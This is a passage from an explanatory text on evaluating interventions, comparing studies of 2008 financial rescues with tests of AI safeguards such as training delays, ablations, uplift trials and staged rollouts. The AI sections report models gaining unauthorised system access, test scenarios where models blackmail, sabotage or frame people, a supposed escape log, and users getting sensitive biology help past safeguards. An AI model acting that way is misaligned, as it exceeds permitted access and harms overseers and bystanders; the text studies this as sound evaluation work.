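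The critique is weaker when the imagined change is small and unexpected. If Congress had rejected TARP a second time, people would have had little time to form new habits before the damage began. The critique applies more strongly to the scenario with no policies at all, because it lasts for years and people would have time to learn that no help is coming.

### A model built from choices

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from the goals of households and businesses and the limits they face. The simulated households and businesses choose what to do under each policy, so their behaviour can change when the evaluator removes an intervention from the model.

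*The Great Escape?* (Del Negro, Eggertsson, Ferrero and Kiyotaki, 2017) used a model of this kind to judge the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. In the model, businesses pay for new investment partly by selling assets they already own. They can sell government bonds whenever they like, but only a fraction of their private assets in any one period. The crisis begins when that fraction suddenly drops.

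Businesses then cannot raise enough money to invest. Investors buy government bonds instead, which pushes the interest rate down to zero. Normally a lower rate would encourage people to spend, but the rate can't fall much further, and prices and wages adjust too slowly to compensate, so output falls. The Federal Reserve helps by exchanging government bonds for private assets, which leaves businesses with more assets they can sell.

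Del Negro and his co-authors had to decide how far the fraction dropped and how long people expected the trouble to last. To set the size of the drop, they used the premium investors pay for assets that are easy to sell. This premium jumped in late 2008, and they chose a drop that produced a similar jump in the model. The expected length of the trouble is harder to measure because it is a belief people held during a panic.

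A much simpler equation shows why that belief matters. Suppose the crisis directly lowers output by 1%. For every 1% that people expect output to be down next quarter, they also cut today's spending by 1.1%. If q is the probability that the crisis continues for another quarter, the total loss is

loss of output = direct loss / (1 − 1.1 × q)

Suppose the Federal Reserve's lending reduces the direct loss from 1% to 0.75%. The effect on output then depends heavily on how long people expect the crisis to last:

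| Expected length of the crisis | Loss without the lending | Loss with it | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | 5.7% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 6 quarters | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| 8 quarters | 27% | 20% | 7% |

The lending has the same direct benefit in every row, but it averts nearly five times as much damage if people expect the crisis to last two years instead of one, because fear of future losses adds so much to the present loss. The actual outcome can still rule out some settings. American output fell by about 4%, so an evaluator could reject the bottom row in this example, where output falls by 20% even with the lending.

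Del Negro and his co-authors conclude that the facilities could have had large effects, and give numerical examples in which the lending prevented a repeat of the Great Depression. The examples show that such a rescue was possible given a believable account of the crisis, but not that it was likely, which depends on what people expected in 2008.

Building a model from people's choices only partly answers Lucas's critique. The evaluator no longer has to assume that old habits will continue, but she still has to assume that she has described people's goals and expectations correctly. If people panic in ways her model does not allow, it can be as wrong as the model it replaced.

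### Six weeks at Anthropic

Structural models are attractive for AI because they can describe events that have never happened. One was recently applied to a delay at the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

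Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

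The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the model's estimate was slightly too low.

In the model, AI development is a loop. Researchers and AI systems find better methods, these lead to better AI systems, and those systems speed up the research. Delaying one training run doesn't stop the loop, because the staff keep working with the AI systems they already have and can use the idle computers for other work.

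Some simple arithmetic shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose the next model would make research faster by a share g. If it arrives 42 days late, the company spends those days doing work that it could have finished in 42/(1 + g) days. The delay to its research is therefore

42 × g / (1 + g) days

If the next model makes research 6% faster, the company loses about 2.4 days. A loss of two to three days corresponds to a speedup of 5% to 8%. A 50% speedup would mean a loss of 14 days, and a doubling of speed would mean a loss of 21. The company would lose the full six weeks only if research stopped altogether, or if the dangerous capabilities depended on the delayed run and the company could not catch up later.

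So the estimate depends mainly on how much progress can continue without the new model. There is good reason to think much of it can. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit how far companies push pretraining. Pachocki himself lists as a weakness that such a limit would not cover advances made outside pretraining.

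How much AI already speeds up research is less certain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. After seeing these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to take over all AI research during 2027. Even the most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

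The estimate of two to three days can still be useful even though the forecast moves so far. An evaluator can run the model with and without the delay, keeping the other assumptions the same, and much of the uncertainty about the date will cancel out in the difference between the two results. But any mistake about how the delay works, such as a wrong figure for how much the next model would help, will remain.

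The same model gives a much larger effect for a different safeguard. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new AI model to help build the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

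A two-week wait can achieve more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the loop each time. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait delays two earlier milestones by about two to four weeks. The two sets of results are broadly consistent, but they come from the same model, so neither confirms the other.

Rivals also limit what one company can achieve. If another developer would have reached the same capabilities three weeks after Anthropic, a delay by Anthropic could postpone their arrival by at most three weeks, unless the rival also slowed down. Amodei hopes for such a response, arguing that responsible practices at one company push others to copy them. But a rival might instead see a chance to take the lead. The Lucas critique applies again because the effect of the delay depends on how others react to it.

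Before using any of these figures, an evaluator should check that there was a delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs. If the company would have started in January anyway, the announced pause delayed nothing. Another replied that passing off such a gap as a pause would be an egregious deception, and that somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

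The estimate of two to three days covers only the delay in dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, which could lower the risk even if those capabilities arrived no later. If the work reduced the probability that someone steals the next model from 5% to 4%, a model of how fast AI improves would not show that benefit. To measure it, we would need to know what the security team would have done if training had started on time.

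### Checks on a simulation

An evaluator can check a structural model by changing the assumption that matters most. If only half of the fall in credit spreads was due to the financial policies, their effect on output in 2011 would drop from $888 billion to roughly $444 billion, assuming it shrinks in proportion. Blinder and Zandi say they tried several assumptions about this share, but their tables give only one set of results, so a reader cannot see how much the conclusion depends on the share.

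It is a harder test to make the model predict something that played no part in fitting it. The 2010 study provides one by accident, because its scenario with all the policies included a forecast of the next two years. The CBPP study reports what actually happened:

| | Forecast in July 2010 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, 2011 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Growth in output, 2012 | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Unemployment, 2011 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
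| Unemployment, 2012 | 8.3% | 8.1% |

The model came close on unemployment in 2012 but overestimated growth over the two years by about five percentage points. Some of the error arose because the government cut back its support for the economy sooner than Blinder and Zandi thought wise. Even so, five points is a large error compared with the 16% by which the policies are supposed to have raised output in 2011. The error in the scenario without any policies could well be greater, because that scenario describes conditions far outside the range of the data the model was fitted to.

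It would be better to test the link between capital and spreads directly. Japan put public money into its large banks in March 1999, when foreign lenders were charging them extra interest. An evaluator could fit the equation without that episode and see whether it predicts how much the extra interest fell.

Nobody can test a prediction about superintelligence in advance, but the forecasters can test smaller ones. Before Anthropic's next model comes out, they could publish how far they expect the delay to set back its release and its scores on standard tests. If the forecasting model is right that research continues almost as before, the company should soon catch up. One release would be weak evidence, since release dates often move by weeks for other reasons, but the same forecasts for a dozen delays at different companies would be informative.

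Finally, the evaluator should publish a range. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimated that the main stimulus law of 2009 had raised output in 2010 by between 0.7% and 4.1%. The Moody's model gave 3.3%, towards the top of that range. A reader who saw only the 3.3% would not know that a respected forecaster thought an effect one-fifth as large was plausible. For Anthropic's delay, the simple formula gives a range from 2 days, if the next model speeds up research by 5%, to 14 days, if it speeds up research by 50%.

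## Deciding what to believe when the methods disagree

Several teams of economists used nearly the same data to study the Term Auction Facility, a rescue measure that the Federal Reserve announced on 12 December 2007, nine months before Lehman failed. Their estimates of its effect ranged from zero to most of a percentage point.

Banks could already borrow from the Federal Reserve through its discount window, but many stayed away because other banks might take such a loan as a sign of weakness. The new facility auctioned loans instead. About twice a month, the Federal Reserve offered a fixed sum, at first $20 billion, usually for 28 days. Banks bid an interest rate, and the highest bidders got the money, all at the same rate. The Federal Reserve sold government securities to offset the loans, so the auctions did not add to the total cash in the banking system and could help only by getting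 cash to the banks that needed it most.

The aim was to lower Libor, the average rate at which large banks said they could borrow from each other. The teams measured three-month Libor as a spread over a safer rate, usually the overnight rate that markets expected. Taylor and Williams (2009) found that this spread averaged 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) before August 2007. It passed 100 in early December, then fell steeply until mid-January. In February 2008, Mishkin suggested that the auctions might have helped to bring such spreads down, but they widened again in March.

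A bank that lends to another charges extra for two reasons. The borrower may default, and the lender may need its cash back before the loan ends. The auctions could do little about default risk, but they could lower the second charge, the liquidity premium, by assuring banks that they could get cash later. Nobody can observe the two charges separately, so each team had to decide what a lower liquidity premium would look like in the data.

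### One series, five answers

Suppose a central bank announces a lending facility on the morning of day 6. The table shows how much banks pay above a safe rate, in basis points, for three kinds of borrowing. Certificates of deposit (CDs) are short-term deposits that banks sell to companies and other investors.

| | Days 1–5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from other banks | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
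| Bonds | 60 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| CDs | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 |

An evaluator could ask any of five reasonable questions about the spread on loans between banks:

| Question | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Was it lower on day 6 than on the other nine days? | 50 − 50 | 0 |
| How far did it move on day 6? | 50 − 60 | −10 |
| Was it lower on average from day 6 onwards? | 40 − 60 | −20 |
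| Did it fall relative to bonds? | (40 − 65) − (60 − 60) | −25 |
| Did it fall relative to CDs? | (40 − 40) − (60 − 60) | 0 |

Each answer is right under a different assumption. The first is right if the effect lasts only a day, and the second if the full effect arrives at once and lasts. The third requires that nothing else changed the spread after day 5. The fourth requires that bonds be a good guide to what would have happened to loans between banks without the facility. The fifth is right if the facility had no effect on CDs. An evaluator cannot tell from the table which of these assumptions holds.

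### The real estimates

Taylor and Williams asked a version of the first question. They estimated how the spread differed on the day of an auction and the four days after it, while holding a measure of default risk constant. They tried three measures of risk and three rates at which banks borrow. Default risk clearly mattered, but the estimates for the auctions were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they concluded there was no robust evidence of an effect.

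They write that no version gave a negative and statistically significant effect. One result seems to be an exception, a fall of 13 basis points summed over the five days, with a standard error of 5. A single exception among 18 results could easily be chance. Some of the other results are more worrying because they suggest that auctions raised the spread by a large and statistically significant amount, which is hard to believe. The data begin in January 2007, so the method partly compares auction days in a crisis with ordinary days before it, and the measures of default risk may not fully correct for the difference.

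McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang (2008), in *The Effect of the Term Auction Facility*, asked the second question. They studied daily changes in the spread, as in an event study, and assumed that if the auctions had an effect, the spread would fall on days with news about them. In the 2017 revision, the spread fell by about 2 basis points on an average event day. It fell by 5.9 basis points on days with announcements, such as news of a larger auction, and by 1.3 on days when the Federal Reserve set the terms, took bids or told banks the results.

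These small drops could add up to a lot. Ten auctions with three such days each would take about 40 basis points off the spread if every drop lasted. But the estimate of 1.3 basis points per day is so imprecise that the total could be anywhere from close to zero to about 80. Taylor and Williams repeated the test with two other rates that banks pay, including the rate on CDs, and found no clear effect of the announcements.

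In *On the effectiveness of the Federal Reserve's new liquidity facilities*, Wu looked for a lasting shift in the spread by comparing it before and after 12 December 2007, controlling for risk. He estimated a reduction of at least 44 basis points. In *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market*, Taylor and Williams (2008) then ran a similar comparison with data up to early May and a different measure of bank risk. Their estimates ranged from a fall of 18 basis points to a rise of 12, and none was statistically significant. They also objected that Wu's risk measure included Washington Mutual, a troubled bank that was not in the Libor survey.

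The largest estimate came from Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch (2009), who modeled weekly interest rates since 1995 with six factors in *Do Central Bank Liquidity Facilities Affect Interbank Lending Rates?* Three factors followed government bonds, two followed the extra yield on the bonds of banks and other financial firms, and the sixth followed Libor relative to those bonds. To estimate rates without the facility, they fixed the sixth factor at its earlier average and left the other five as they were. By this method, Libor would have been about 70 basis points higher on average up to July 2008, and 82 higher on the last day of their data.

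### Did Libor fall, or did bond yields rise?

The model's estimate depends on treating financial firms' bonds as a comparison group for loans between banks. *The Effectiveness of Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Thornton, 2010) argued that the announcement of the auctions made this comparison unreliable. Several central banks acted together that day, and investors may have concluded that the crisis was worse than they had thought. They would then have demanded more interest on the bonds, and Libor would have looked low by comparison even if the auctions had done nothing.

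His best evidence comes from CDs. Christensen and his co-authors say the gap between Libor and bond yields arose because banks worry about running short of cash, while most bond investors do not. Most CD buyers are not banks either, so by their account a similar gap should have opened between Libor and the CD rate, but that gap widened by only a few basis points.

The model's results give another reason for doubt. Between August and mid-December 2007, Libor was on average only 8 basis points higher than its usual relationship with bonds would imply. If that was all the stress peculiar to lending between banks, it is odd that the facility could have removed 70 basis points. A defender could say the crisis would have got worse without the facility, or that easy access to Federal Reserve loans made lending between banks safer than normal. Both are possible, but the model does not test either.

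Some of Thornton's other evidence is weaker than it looks. He shows that the yields on industrial companies' bonds also rose relative to Libor after the announcement, and takes this as a sign of fear. But the same thing would happen if Libor fell and bond yields did not change. Libor did fall at first. In his data, its spread over government bills dropped sharply after the announcement, while the spreads on three kinds of corporate bond did not. Libor's spread reached a low of 84 basis points on 12 February 2008, then rejoined the others at about 150 by late March.

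Thornton then estimated the effect with a before-and-after comparison like Wu's, and got a reduction of 34 basis points. When he also held the CD rate constant, the estimate fell to 3. He concluded that the auctions had little or no effect. But a bank that can borrow cheaply at an auction does not need to offer as high a rate on its CDs, so the auctions probably lowered the CD rate as well. Holding it constant would remove most of the effect he was trying to measure, as in the last row of the made-up example.

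### Which way is each estimate likely to be wrong?

An evaluator who cannot find an unbiased method can still ask whether each estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

| Method | Estimated reduction, in basis points | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction days against other days (Taylor and Williams) | No robust effect | Too small | A lasting effect lowers the spread on the other days too |
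| Change on event days (McAndrews and colleagues) | About 2 per event | Probably too small | Investors may expect the news, or take it as a bad sign |
| Before against after (Wu) | At least 44 | Depends on the end date | The usual strain at the end of the year passed in January, and Bear Stearns collapsed in March |
| Against bonds (Christensen and colleagues) | About 70 | Too large | Investors may have grown more afraid of financial firms' bonds |
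| Against CDs (Thornton) | 3 | Too small | The auctions probably lowered CD rates too |

If one estimate is too low and another is too high, the true effect lies between them. Economists call this bracketing. Here, the average reduction up to mid-2008 was probably between 3 and 70 basis points. Reporting this wide range is more honest than choosing one study or averaging all five. An average would mean little because most of the errors may run in the same direction and so not cancel out.

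A bracket is only as reliable as the arguments about whether each estimate is too high or too low. Wu's estimate cannot serve as either end, because it is probably too high if the data stop in January and too low if they continue through the spring. The estimates must also measure the same thing over roughly the same period. Christensen's later article, *Have the Fed Liquidity Facilities Had an Effect on Libor?* (2009), reported a reduction of about 300 basis points between late October 2008 and mid-January 2009. By then the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and putting capital into banks, so that figure does not belong in a bracket for the auctions.

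Within the range, a reduction of a few tens of basis points that faded after about three months would fit most of the evidence. Taylor and Williams's five-day window would be too short to capture it, and a method that assumes a permanent shift would fit it poorly because it faded. The end of the year could explain part of the same pattern, so even this conclusion is tentative.

### Tests that could have gone the other way

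Some evidence would have looked much the same whether or not the auctions worked. For example, the auctions grew from $20 billion to $75 billion by May 2008, yet the spread stayed high. This could mean that the extra lending achieved nothing, or that the Federal Reserve lent more because the strain was growing.

A reversal of the intervention is more informative. On 1 February 2008, the European Central Bank said it would not take part in that month's auctions, which meant fewer dollars for European banks. On 11 March it said it would rejoin. If the auctions lowered the spread, the spread should have risen on the first announcement and fallen on the second. A panic that was fading by itself would not produce that pattern. McAndrews and his co-authors counted 1 February as an event with the opposite sign but averaged it with all the others. Two days would have been too few to show whether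 the auctions worked, but reporting them separately would have let readers see whether the spread moved as predicted.

The comparison with CDs was also a real test, because the explanation that Christensen and his co-authors gave for their result predicted a gap. Hardly any gap appeared. They had checked their model's estimates of default risk against the price of five-year insurance on the debt of the banks in the Libor survey, and the two moved closely together. But Christensen criticises other teams for relying on five-year insurance, because short-term risk was rising faster than long-term risk. The same criticism applies to his own team's check.

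### Who chose the test, and when?

A researcher who can choose among many reasonable tests after seeing the data can end up with the answer she expected, even without bad faith. Taylor and Williams posted their first paper on 2 April 2008. Wu's came out the same month, McAndrews and his co-authors followed on 1 May, and Taylor and Williams replied on 23 May. By then everyone could see how the spread had moved since December. Taylor and Williams admitted that economic theory gave no clear guidance on how to represent the auctions in such a test. They first assumed an effect only on the day of the auction and later allowed five days.

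Knowing who employed the researchers is useful, but it explains little of their disagreement here. McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang wrote their first version at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which ran the auctions, and Taylor was a prominent critic of the Federal Reserve's response to the crisis. But Williams worked at the San Francisco bank, as did Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch, who reached the opposite conclusion. Thornton, the most sceptical, worked at the St. Louis bank.

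A better check is to try each method on invented data where the true effect is known. McAndrews and his co-authors generated 100,000 series that wandered from day to day much as the real spread did, and added a permanent drop of 2 basis points starting on one day. The one-day version of Taylor and Williams's method detected the drop only 5% of the time, about as often as it would give a false alarm if there were no drop. Wu's method detected it 71% of the time. But when the drop lasted only a day, Wu's method still gave a significant result 71% of the time, even though its average estimate was close to zero. Its significance tests were therefore unreliable.

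In the simulation, the method that McAndrews and his co-authors preferred was right on average, but it detected the drop only about 10% of the time because the spread typically moved by 3 basis points a day anyway. The method needs many events to work. McAndrews's team designed the simulation themselves, years after the dispute began, and did not test the five-day version that Taylor and Williams had published. Ideally, the rival teams would agree on the simulated data first, then each commit to a method before seeing the real series.

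### Process tracing

All these studies try to infer the effect from movements in a few interest rates. An evaluator can also look for evidence of the steps by which the intervention was supposed to work, which political scientists call process tracing. She asks what evidence she must find if the intervention worked, and what evidence would be surprising if it hadn't.

The first kind of check is called a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to stay in the running. The second is a smoking-gun test. Some illustrative figures show how differently they work:

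| | Chance of finding the evidence if the intervention worked | Chance if it did not | If she finds it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 in favour | 8 to 1 against |
| Smoking-gun test | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 in favour | 1.4 to 1 against |

An obvious hoop test for the auctions is whether banks wanted the money, and they did. Between 52 and 93 banks bid in each of the first ten auctions, and their bids totaled between 1.25 and 3.08 times the amount on offer. If few had bid, it would have been hard to argue that the facility relieved a shortage. But passing this test proves little, because banks might also bid eagerly for a cheap loan they did not need.

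We can learn more from which banks borrowed. The Federal Reserve at first kept their names secret, then released records of all 4,214 loans. *An Empirical Analysis of the Fed's Term Auction Facility* (Benmelech 2012) found that 58% of the money went to foreign banks, many of which had debts in dollars but took most of their deposits in other currencies. Foreign banks were also more likely than American banks to offer asset-backed securities as collateral, when these were hard to sell. We would expect this if the auctions got dollars to banks that were short of them.

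The price that banks paid is more conclusive evidence. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, bidders paid between 37 and 150 basis points more than they would have paid at the discount window, though the difference was much smaller at many auctions in the summer of 2008. A bank has little reason to pay extra unless it needs the cash and is afraid to be seen borrowing at the window. This is strong evidence that the facility reached banks that the discount window had failed to help, but it does not show that banks then paid less to borrow from each other.

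The next step is what the banks did with the money. A study by Allen Berger and colleagues, which Schoenherr (2014) describes, found that banks that borrowed more from the auctions and the discount window also lent more to companies and households. The facility passes another hoop test, but it may not have caused the extra lending, because banks with more customers asking for loans would also have had more reason to borrow.

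The evidence doesn't show the most important step, which is whether banks became more willing to lend to each other for three months at a time. They should have if the auctions lowered the liquidity premium, but Taylor and Williams point out that they had no records of such loans, only the rates. An internal memo from December 2007 in which a bank's treasurer approved three-month loans because the bank could now count on the auctions would be better evidence than another regression, but none of these studies has one.

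Process tracing suits AI interventions because developers can keep detailed records and often have only one case to judge. If OpenAI's pause of September 2026 lowered the risk, the company's records should pass a hoop test by showing that engineers repaired weaknesses between 20 September and 1 October that they would otherwise have repaired later. A smoking gun would be a log of a model trying to escape, after training resumed, by a route that would still have been open without the pause.

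## Testing an AI safeguard directly and keeping the evidence

An AI developer can save a copy of a model, give it a task, then restore the copy and set the same task with a safeguard added. This comes close to observing both potential outcomes for a single case, which is impossible for the 2008 crisis because nobody can rerun it without the rescue. The developer can repeat the test thousands of times, so chance matters far less than it did in the studies of the Federal Reserve's auctions. But the developer can't copy the people who use the model or the world they use it in, so a safeguard that works in a test may do much less outside it.

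### Before and after the safeguard

The simplest design tests what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards and how it responds to dangerous requests afterwards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish both results, since a model can look safe either because it refuses to help or because it doesn't know enough to help. In the second case, the safeguards may fail as soon as the developer applies them to a more capable model.

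The example used four models that are now obsolete. One set of questions, worded harmlessly, tested knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. A second set reworded those questions as requests an attacker might make.

| Model | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
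| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A thief who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have got a more knowledgeable assistant than one who stole Gemini, even though the last column alone makes the last three models look equally safe. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so their knowledge scores are a substitute for a true "before" test, which only the developer could run.

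Running that test has its own risks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in another organisation's test environment let the models reach the internet. A model without its safeguard therefore needs tighter containment than the finished product.

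### Removing one part

A safeguard often has several parts. To find out which of them matter, the developer can run an ablation, which means removing one part, leaving the rest in place and repeating the test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used ablation on a method for training Anthropic's models to behave better. In the training conversations, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted and rewrote the users' questions, then drafted answers and rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. The researchers trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on these conversations, then put that model in fictional situations that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

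| Training | Share of tests in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Full method | about 1% |
| Full method without rewriting the questions | 2% |
| Full method without rewriting the answers | 19% |

The full method lowers the rate by 21 percentage points, but 18 of those points are lost if Claude doesn't rewrite the answers. Rewriting the questions makes no clear difference. This evidence is firmer than Blinder and Zandi's because Kutasov's team trained each version, while Blinder and Zandi removed policies from a model of the economy.

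As with the stimulus and the bank rescue, two parts of a safeguard that back each other up can both look unimportant if the evaluator removes them one at a time, so she should also remove them together.

Some designs make it easier to remove one part of a model without changing the rest. Researchers at Anthropic have studied models that keep dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off. An evaluator could compare the same model with and without that knowledge.

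### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help, which testing the model by itself doesn't show. The trial gives some participants, chosen at random, access to the model and compares how well they do on a task with how well the others do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

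The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

People with AI did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher with AI than without. Pooling the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

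The trial measured the danger without the safeguard, because the companies' safety filters were switched off. If AI without filters gives people no real help, the filters have nothing to prevent. To measure what the filters prevent, the trial would have needed a third group using the same models with the filters on.

AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests.

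The gap between the two results may be due to laboratory skills that text can't teach, bad advice from the models, or both. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial is a poor guide to what people could do with current models. Even during the trial's eight weeks, two new models came out and the participants began using them.

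Both trials compared AI with no AI at all, which is the right way to measure how much AI in general adds to the danger. A single developer deciding whether to add a filter would need a control group with access to other companies' models, because a user whom the filter stops may turn to one of those.

### Staged and randomised rollout

A developer can test a new model or safeguard in real use by giving it to some users before others. Futurism reported that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for months, then released a version called Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards in June 2026. A staged release like this lets a developer find problems while few people are exposed to them. But it isn't a fair test of the safeguards if the early users differ from the later ones and the safeguards change between stages.

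Choosing the order at random would solve the first problem. A company with a million accounts could add a new monitoring system to a random half of them in March and to the rest in April. Suppose that by the end of March, reviewers have confirmed 120 cases of serious misuse among the accounts with the system and 200 among the others. Chance would typically change this gap by about 18 cases, so the monitoring almost certainly made a difference. If nobody moved between the two groups, it prevented about 80 cases. But suppose 20 of the 200 cases came from people who switched to unmonitored accounts because of the monitoring. Then people from the monitored half caused 140 cases (the 120 plus these 20), and the unmonitored half would have had 180 without them, so the monitoring prevented only about 40.

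This design is ethical only if the accounts that wait keep all their existing safeguards. Users should also know that the company runs such tests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited how much the new model would help with AI research, and dropped the policy after researchers accused it of sabotage. A company that secretly varied its safeguards could expect a similar reaction. In blinded medical trials, patients agree to take part without knowing which treatment they will get. A developer could likewise announce that safeguards will vary within certain limits, without telling each user which version they have.

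### When a test score can stand in for harm

All these designs measure a surrogate outcome, such as refusals, test scores or confirmed misuse, because the disaster itself is too rare to measure. A surrogate is valid for judging a safeguard if the safeguard's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the harm. A correlation between the surrogate and the harm isn't enough.

Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a later randomised trial of about 1,500 patients, 8.3% of those taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those taking a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate measure, irregular heartbeats, but were killing people in some other way.

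In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition that rules out such cases. People with the same surrogate value should have the same risk of harm, whether or not they received the treatment. The heart drugs fail this condition because patients who took them had a different risk from untreated patients with equally regular heartbeats. For an AI safeguard, the condition means that two models with the same test score should be equally dangerous in use, even if only one of them got its score through the safeguard.

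AI developers can now improve their models' test scores very quickly. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure, such as violations of privacy. It found changes that raised the scores in all ten without making the models less capable. The article also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". As developers get faster at raising a score, they need more evidence that it still predicts harm.

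### Training on cases like the test

An experiment by Kutasov's team shows how a surrogate can fail. Before developing the advice conversations, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation much like those in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests and did not give in. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The rate fell much further, to about 3%, when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. The problem had almost disappeared, judging by the tests alone.

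The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on cases like the tests did not improve the audit results. Training on the advice conversations did, even though it used only about one twenty-eighth as much data and lowered the test score no further. So the two models had nearly the same test score but behaved differently elsewhere. If we treat the audit as a closer measure of harm, the test score fails Prentice's condition.

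The difference between the two kinds of data helps explain why training on the advice conversations also improved the AI's behaviour in the tests. In the tests, the AI faces a temptation and must act, whereas in the advice conversations it explains to a human facing a dilemma what would be right. A model can't learn from such conversations to recognise the test situation and avoid one particular mistake, so if its score improves, it has probably learned something more general.

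A comparison of two models Anthropic has released supports the same conclusion. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

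Kutasov's team also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well. This reduced the model's blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less carry-over from training on documents about AIs that behave well or badly. Training on the bad examples made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so both results may be right.

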